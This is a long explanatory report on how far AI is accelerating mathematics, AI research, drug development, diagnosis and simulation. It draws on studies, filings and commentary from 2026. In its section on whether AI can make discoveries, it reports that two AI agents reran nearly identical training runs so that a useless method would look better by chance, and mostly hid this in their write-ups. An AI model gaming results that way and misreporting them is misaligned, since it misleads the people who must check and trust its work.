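Understanding has proved harder to speed up. When the Unique Games proof came out, Moshkovitz said it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It relies on what Moshkovitz called a "completely new bizarre code", and it cites earlier work without explaining how it gets around known obstacles. Aaronson (2026) published these reactions the next day in *The Mathocalypse* and added that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. Two months later, Woit (2026) still described most of the output in *The Singularity* as vast amounts of Lean code that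 people can't read.

AI may help with this too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction achieves, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three then verified the work, simplified it and made it clearer. In such a project, people do the work of a very good editor, and how fast they do it determines how soon the paper comes out.

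OpenAI says it will pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding the major results. This fits Jones's prediction that money moves toward the tasks that stay slow.

### Is solving problems the point?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many areas of the subject, but wrote that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal", which is conceptual understanding.

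The medallists based their argument on what used to happen after somebody solved a famous problem. The solution almost always contained a new idea, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and connected to what they knew until it was fit for a textbook. Students learned their craft in the process. If companies rush to announce solutions with poor explanations and missing citations, the problem is no longer open and this process may never happen. The medallists feared that mass production of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Within five days more than 7,200 people had signed.

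The best reply came from a Fields medallist who declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but disputed that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems, and Gowers saw no reason to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

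The reply refutes the claim that mathematics has one primary goal, but it gives the problem solvers little comfort, because AI threatens what they enjoy most. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He admits that language models have removed a main motive for that work by proving theorems without its insights.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan pointed out that universities have long rewarded producing papers, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming good at it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a verified machine proof is one more tool for them. Finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and now a satellite receiver does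 it for people with no expertise.

Nguyen's claim matters more for the speed of other fields than what mathematicians enjoy. The mathematician Henry Cohn takes the opposite view to Nguyen in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He thinks usefulness and understanding are inseparable, because people who lack the understanding can't work out what they need to know. Non-mathematicians seldom ask the mathematical question whose answer would help them most, so Cohn considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all".

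Both seem right about different questions. A ship's captain already knows that the ship's position matters, so an answer without an explanation is enough. An engineer with a vague idea that some equation might describe a turbine's vibrations needs help from someone who understands both the equation and the turbine. AI could come to fill that role, but producing proofs that nobody reads wouldn't help the engineer.

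### What follows quickly, and what does not

Faster coding reaches users soonest because people can install a better program the day it is ready. DeBardeleben expects scientific software to become so easy to produce that researchers will write a program for one analysis and then throw it away. Proofs that a program meets its specification should also become more common, since they were rare in large part because they took so much labour to write. Better methods for factoring encryption keys would also take effect quickly, because attackers don't need anyone's approval to use them.

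The new mathematics is less immediately useful than people might expect from its fame. Many of the theorems establish what computers can't do, or confirm what people already assumed. Programmers had long designed algorithms assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so they don't need to change anything now that it is proved. Engineers will still simulate air and water with approximate methods, which the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't speed up. One of the October results shows that a certain aid for quantum computers always exists, but, as Aaronson notes, the paper gives no efficient way to construct it.

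Even the new algorithms may have little practical effect. OpenAI's method for multiplying whole numbers broke a barrier from the 1960s by lowering an exponent from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which saves less than one part in a trillion for numbers with a billion digits. The algorithm for connecting a network removes a factor that is at most 4 for any network anyone could store.

Matrix multiplication is more interesting because AI models spend most of their computing time on it, so a practical improvement would be valuable. The October release cut the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. With equal overheads, that would more than halve the work for tables with 1,000 rows. But the previous record methods had such large overheads that nobody used them, and engineers will have to test whether the new one does better on real chips.

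Technologies made of matter, like the bridge coatings, speed up only in the part of their development that consists of code and calculation.

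## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it should speed up early, as other software work has. Its speed is especially important because it produces better AI. Suppose a new kind of battery needs 12 more years of development at today's pace, and AI triples that pace, so the battery arrives in four years. If AI research speeds up enough to produce superintelligence in two years, the battery comes too late to affect the period before superintelligence. The same would be true of most other technologies, so an intelligence explosion could take place in an otherwise familiar world. If AI research speeds up only a little, those technologies have much longer to change who has power and what tools exist.

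### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Code output is a poor guide to research speed because code is only one input to research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has illustrated this with a simple model in which engineers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if writing code took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. So a 45-fold rise in code can't mean 45 times as many projects of the old kind, and much of the new code must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

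Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers more than code, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which are closely related to the one being rated. It also doesn't measure how much sooner the work got done.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. The measure counts wasted agent time the same as productive time.

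Some of OpenAI's other figures are more informative. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team stopped holding them, so agents seem to have removed a source of delay. But high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to intervene at least once. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025.

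In newer figures that OpenAI published in November, agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after its training). An average over such different tasks is little help in predicting which ones will become the bottleneck.

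### Can AI make a discovery on its own?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this by asking AI agents to match a recent human invention. The invention was a method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper describing the invention and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to devise a new method that beat a strong existing one.

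Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain but made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and they mostly hid this in their write-ups. People had to check everything, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

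GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably learned about the human method in training but still couldn't fully match it. Having the right idea was therefore not enough, but the test covers only one invention, so it can't show how common that problem is.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research questions with no fixed score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the web. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

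They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept pointing out the flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

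The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are a very small sample. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different agent software led to much the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain the result.

Models show weak judgement on other tests too. METR tracks the length of task that leading models can complete, which had been doubling every four months. In November 2026, it added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning research challenges on which all five models tested fell short of the target.

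Some evidence points in the other direction. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model after a rather vague instruction. That is real AI development, though it mostly involved applying known methods.

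### Is AI itself improving faster?

A company could write far more code and run far more experiments without making better models any sooner. To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

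Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured progress with an index that combines results from many tests into one score per model. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

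METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers were confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that document.

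AI can nearly double the pace of progress even though it does badly at independent research. METR measured people and AI working together, whereas the tests of discovery removed the people. A researcher with good judgement can choose the question and leave the agents to do what they did well for Kirgis and colleagues. METR's index also covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to improve by trial and error. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a known score. If it depends mostly on raising known scores, their agents' failures matter less for the speed of AI progress than they might seem to.

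### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because software makes better use of that power. Suppose each source provides half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If software provides two thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

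Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally and combine as a geometric mean. With no extra chips, software that improves three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much research work, because 3 is the geometric mean of 1 and 9. The range of two to three times faster software progress corresponds to four to nine times as much research work.

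Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. That brings Cotra's rough estimate for the present to ten, meaning that a researcher would in effect do ten days of work each day.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten. But this adds little confidence, because METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cotra's figure also depends on the geometric mean, and therefore on how well extra work can make up for a shortage of chips.

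### The software feedback loop

In a *software feedback loop*, AI improves AI software, and the better software then does more research on the same chips. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, an explosion requires each doubling of the total research effort since the field began to at least double the amount of research the software can do on the same chips.

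Suppose people and machines have put in 100 units of effort so far, and AI now adds 100 units a year. Each round doubles the total, to 200, then 400, then 800, so the three rounds need 100, 200 and 400 units of new effort. For simplicity, assume the better software comes into use only at the end of each round.

The second round requires 200 units. If each doubling makes the software three times as good, AI supplies 300 units a year and the round takes eight months. If each doubling makes the software only 1.5 times as good, AI supplies 150 units a year and the round takes 16 months.

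| Effect of each doubling of effort | First round | Second round | Third round | Software after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 3 times as good | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 27 times as good |
| Software 2 times as good | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times as good |
| Software 1.5 times as good | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 3.4 times as good |

In the top row, each round takes two thirds as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many rounds would fit into three years. In practice, the software would reach physical limits long before that, because a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of computation. The middle row gives steady exponential growth, which is still fast. In the bottom row, AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly.

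It is unclear which row describes the real world. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. METR's finding doesn't settle the question either, because AI could double the pace once by taking over the engineering, even if returns are in the bottom row. A better sign of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that keeps rising while the supply of chips and people grows no faster than before.

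### Do scarce chips stop the loop?

The main objection is that ideas about AI have to be tested on chips, and a million artificial researchers would still have to share the same data centres. Two models described earlier both fit the available data but differ on whether extra thinking can replace computing power.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on which of Jones's averages is used. Suppose AI provides 100 times as much research work while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, and the two matter equally. With a geometric mean, software improves ten times as fast. With θ at −1, it improves not quite twice as fast, and adding more research work could never more than double the original rate.

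Chips are scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training and experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI had plenty of chips, that work would already have been running.

One reply is that AI can get more out of each experiment. It can catch a bug before a run starts, stop a failing run early, or try an idea on a small model first. If this doubles what researchers learn from each hour of computing, the ceiling in the θ = −1 case rises from two times to four. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, but this helps less if researchers must retest ideas that work in small models on the largest ones, which keep growing.

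A second reply relies on what has already happened. In Cotra's calculation, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Software couldn't speed up that much with θ at −1 and a fixed supply of chips for experiments. So if METR's estimate is right, either the bottleneck is weaker than a θ of −1 implies or Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. There isn't enough public evidence to determine which. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

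### What experts expect

Before METR published its estimate, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra now thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations are based on only a few months of data. Todd also assumes that the remaining 74% of the work is about as easy for AI to take over as the first 26%. That seems doubtful, because much of what remains probably needs judgement that AI still lacks.

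OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. But that progress is a weaker guide to AI research, because nothing like the proof checker Lean can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

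The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A drug that enters clinical trials now and takes eight years to reach patients would still be in trials at Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field, but doctors would have been prescribing it for about six years by Erdil's median date.

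## How much faster could biology and medicine advance?

Amodei predicts that once millions of artificial geniuses exist, AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period has probably not started, because AI in 2026 still does badly at independent research. But his reasons for the prediction also help to show what weaker AI could do.

Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or change them precisely. These discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks that enough talented researchers could make them at ten times the present rate. The same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known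 about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we now know which odd feature of bacteria proved useful. Bacteria have many odd features, and a clever researcher in 1990 might have had to investigate a lot of them before finding one that edits genes. More minds and more laboratory benches would both have helped, but we can't tell from this example how much each would have mattered.

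The strongest reason to doubt that medicine will advance much faster is the need for testing. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years. It rose even though chemists gained computer-aided design and machines that screen huge numbers of compounds. Clinical trials account for much of the cost, and each new drug has to improve on a growing list of older ones.

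Amodei replies that earlier tools sped up single steps, whereas powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that also designs and directs the experiments. This is a good answer for laboratory work, but it is less convincing for trials, where much of the waiting is for changes in people's bodies.

### From a target to the pharmacy

A drug project begins with a *target*, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then test it on cells and animals. Trials in people come next. Phase I mainly tests safety and how the body handles the drug, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III tests whether it works in a larger group. Finally, regulators review the evidence.

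Finding a target and a good molecule typically takes four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The trials take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer drug trials. The whole process takes about 10 to 15 years for drugs in general.

The table splits an imaginary 12.5-year programme into plausible stages. It uses real pass rates, which Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, calculated from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023.

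| Stage | Time in the example | Share that pass | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 4 years | Not counted | Most of the search and design |
| Animal tests | 1 year | Not counted | Planning and analysis |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 47.3% | Recruitment and paperwork |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 28.0% | Recruitment and paperwork |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 55.0% | Recruitment and paperwork |
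| Review | 1 year | 91.8% | Preparing and checking documents |

If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, that stage would take about five months instead of four years. The whole programme would then take 8.9 years instead of 12.5, making it only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time, the programme would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

Using AI for paperwork could save a little more time. The drug company Merck reports that AI cut the time to write and review the first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Such figures come from companies that use or sell the tools, and *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* found that nobody had independently replicated them. One seller of such software says a report is normally finished 83 days after the trial's data are final. If AI could write and approve the reports for all three phases instantly, the programme would be at most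 eight months shorter, and about 1.5 times as fast as the original.

### More drugs from the same trials

Developing each drug faster does not by itself permanently increase the number of good drugs that arrive each year. If discovery takes 3.6 years less but companies start as many projects as before, each drug arrives 3.6 years sooner, and the number of approvals per year eventually returns to its old level. A higher success rate raises approvals per year permanently, even if no trial gets shorter.

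The next table follows 100 drugs that enter Phase I. The second row uses a 75% Phase I pass rate, which the health data company IQVIA (2026) found for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years. The doubled Phase II rate is hypothetical.

| Pass rates | Drugs entering Phase II | Drugs entering Phase III | Drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2014–2023 | 47 | 13 | 6.7 |
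| Phase I rises to 75% | 75 | 21 | 10.6 |
| Phase II doubles to 56% | 47 | 26 | 13.4 |
| Both | 75 | 42 | 21.2 |

Better results in Phase I lead to more approvals only if someone can run the extra Phase II and III trials. Otherwise, the additional drugs wait to be tested. Better results in Phase II are worth more because the same number of Phase II trials produces more useful drugs, although companies still have to pay for more Phase III trials.

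Better drugs can also make trials shorter. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge numbers of patients to measure a small benefit. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by only a few months.

More effective drugs can be tested in smaller, shorter trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. A trial that needs 1,000 patients, enrols 25 a month and follows each for a year takes 52 months. If the drug worked twice as well, the trial would need 250 patients and take 22 months.

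However, follow-up still takes a year, and a small trial may miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, the chance of at least one case is 63% among 1,000 people taking the drug and 22% among 250.

Volunteers may also become scarcer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could produce many treatments for narrow groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit. A drug for one of five equally common subtypes of a disease has a fifth as many possible volunteers. By the same square rule, its trial will fill as quickly as a general drug's if the drug works about 2.2 times as well, and more slowly if its benefit is smaller. So narrow treatments don't have to slow medicine down, but they would if they worked only slightly better than general ones.

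### What AI has delivered so far

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Researchers have also used language models trained on genomes to design viruses that attack bacteria, which could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. These tools speed up the first stage in the table.

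AI also proposes hypotheses. In Google's Co-Scientist, several AI agents debate and rank ideas about biomedicine. DeBardeleben describes how researchers used it to look for new uses for old drugs, new drug targets and explanations for antibiotic resistance. Human experts chose which proposals were tested in the laboratory, so the experiments show what the system and the experts can do together, but not how often the system's ideas would be right without that selection.

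The clearest test of AI drug design is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target and design the molecule, which took about 18 months in all. The first trial began in 2021. A later Phase IIa trial included 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Lung function improved by 98.4 millilitres (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*), and higher doses worked better. The investigators still wanted longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients.

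In July 2026, Insilico Medicine was starting a Phase III trial of a drug developed with AI (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). About five years had passed since the drug's first trial began, more than three times as long as the discovery stage took. AI saved Insilico around three years in the discovery stage, but doctors still don't know whether the drug works better than the standard treatment.

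Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, has got further. In two Phase III studies, about half of the patients had nearly clear skin after 16 weeks and around 30% had completely clear skin, according to Aigazine. That was better than both a placebo and an established pill. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* credits AI with the design, but companies use that label loosely. It can mean that AI ran the whole discovery process or only that it helped find the first promising molecule, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes. Zasocitinib also blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a pill already on the market. The trials are therefore weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat a disease, even though they are good evidence about the molecule itself.

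Jayatunga and colleagues surveyed the pipelines of over 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

One explanation of the gap is that Phase I success depends mostly on the molecule, while Phase II success depends on whether the target matters for the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes this view, on which AI makes well-behaved molecules but doesn't yet choose better targets. Bender and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that most of these companies work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Comparing AI-designed and conventional molecules for the same targets could distinguish between the two explanations.

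The Phase II result comes from too few drugs to support a firm conclusion. The reviews describe a 40% success rate as normal for the industry, but Citeline puts the industry rate at 28%. If the true rate were 28%, a group of ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

AI drug companies have also had clear failures. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed little benefit in its trial, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its leading drug failed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Such failures are not unusual, since most drugs in the industry fail in Phase II.

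IQVIA found that drug development across the industry had slowed, with times matching the longest of the past decade. This is weak evidence about current AI's effect, because a drug that finishes a 12.5-year programme in 2026 began it in 2013 or 2014. Even if AI were already transforming the first stage, the effect would not appear in approvals for years.

### Diagnosis

Diagnosis can change sooner, because better software can help doctors use treatments that already exist. In October 2026 Microsoft published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors. One member keeps a list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and a fourth objects to wasteful spending.

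*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test than an older kind that gives a model all the facts and a set of answers to choose from. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about a patient, then has to ask questions and order medical tests before naming the disease. A second language model holds the case file and reveals only what a question or medical test would uncover. It makes up a plausible result for any ordered test that the real patient never had. Physicians reviewed 508 of this model's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

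EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians who could use textbooks and online references got 36% right. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and physicians got 47%. The physicians worked alone, without specialists, but in a hospital they would ask a colleague if they were stuck on a rare disease. The emergency cases are probably a better guide to ordinary medicine, and the gap there is still large.

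All the cases were simulated, so the study can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to the system and physicians assess them independently.

In an earlier study that found a smaller gap, an OpenAI model got 67% of emergency diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked only from text. TechSpot reports that David Reich of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York said such a system may be ready for use, but that nobody yet knows how to fit it into clinical work in a way that improves care. Such a system faces a much shorter wait than a new drug does, though a correct diagnosis helps little if there is no treatment.

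### What comes late, and what regulators could change

Work on cells and animals should speed up later than design and diagnosis, particularly if automated laboratories spread. But cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months. Treatments for chronic disease and ageing come last. Directly testing whether a drug keeps 50-year-olds healthy at 80 takes 30 years. Clinical trials protect patients, but the delays they cause don't slow an attacker, because biological weapons don't need trials.

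Researchers can shorten a long trial by measuring something that changes earlier, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Regulators can accept such a marker as evidence, but only once someone has established that changing the marker changes the disease. AI could search health records for promising markers, but as Tomašev and colleagues explain, these records show correlation, not causation. Amodei hopes that AI will build cell and animal models, or simulations, that predict much better what happens in people. That would help most with ageing, but each model would also need checking against human results.

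Regulators have more control over paperwork, queues and the order of the steps. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. The vaccines were an especially favourable case because they worked very well and the virus was spreading fast, so researchers could count enough infections within months. No reform could produce the same speed for a disease that takes ten years to get worse.

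In an optimistic case, AI makes discovery in the 12.5-year programme ten times as fast and halves the time for animal tests. Stronger drugs and simpler rules cut Phase I to a year and halve Phase II, Phase III and the review. The programme then takes 4.9 years, about 2.6 times as fast as before. Amodei's projection assumes a delay of only about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well.

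The difference between one year and five matters most when researchers have to learn from one drug before they can design the next. If only the third attempt to treat a disease succeeds, and each attempt has to wait for the one before, success takes more than 37 years at today's pace, about 15 with the faster programme and three with Amodei's. For such diseases, his ten-year timeline therefore depends on far shorter trials, which AI can't achieve through better design alone. For a disease that the first good drug can treat, five years is soon enough, and researchers could work on many such diseases at once if they had the patients and doctors to run the trials.

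## Which physical technologies would speed up most?

Physical technologies avoid the slowest steps in medicine, because engineers can test a battery without volunteers or years of follow-up. But someone still has to make the battery, and AI speeds up making things much less than designing them. The technologies that gain most early on will therefore probably be those that can be tested mostly by computer, or those whose first physical test is quick and cheap.

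### Simulation

Much of engineering already uses calculations in place of experiments. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air and heat move between them in steps of a few minutes. An AI model instead learns from decades of weather records to predict tomorrow's weather directly from today's. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then takes very little.

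Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, measured how such replacements turn out across science. They gathered 2,507 comparisons in 27 disciplines from 268 papers, each of which tested at least two methods on the same problem and gave some indication of cost. In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, replaced an older method. The older method was either scientific computing, which calculates from known laws as the conventional weather model does, or traditional statistics, which finds patterns in data with simpler formulas.

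On average, AI was about 614 times cheaper than scientific computing but ten times more expensive than traditional statistics.

| What AI replaced | Better and cheaper | Better but more expensive | Cheaper but worse | Worse and more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | 41.1% | 6.7% | 44.8% | 7.4% |
| Traditional statistics | 13.9% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 23.6% |

The figure of 614 is rough. It comes from only 137 comparisons, the papers measured cost in different ways, and the median saving was about 330-fold.

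A less accurate method can still help a great deal if it needs much less computing time. Suppose an engineer has enough computing time for 20 runs of a slow simulation. A method that needs 1/614 as much can make about 6,000 rough predictions in the time of ten runs, and the engineer can use the other ten runs to check the best of them. The engineer then considers about 6,000 designs instead of 20, and the simulation still checks every design that goes forward.

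The gains vary greatly between fields. AI was both better and cheaper in 38.3% of comparisons in Earth and space science, 21.7% in a group that includes physics, chemistry, materials and energy, and 8.0% in the life sciences. In engineering, which includes robotics, AI was both better and cheaper in 15.3% of comparisons and both worse and more expensive in 39.0%, though these figures come from only 59 comparisons.

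Part of the variation comes from what AI replaced, since life scientists mostly use traditional statistics. But Earth science did much better than the physical sciences, even though AI replaced nearly the same mix of methods in both. A likely reason is that Earth science has more data. Meteorologists have decades of daily observations, whereas in materials science, scarce data is one of the main obstacles for AI, according to *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026).

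The papers end in early 2025, so the averages probably understate what AI can do now. AI was both better and cheaper than scientific computing in 30.5% of comparisons in 2016–2019, rising to 49.5% in 2020–2024. But researchers may be keener to publish comparisons that their new method wins, which would make AI look better than it is.

The study also leaves out AI agents that operate existing simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run a complex materials simulation from start to finish. This saves a specialist's time even if the calculation takes as long as before.

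### Materials

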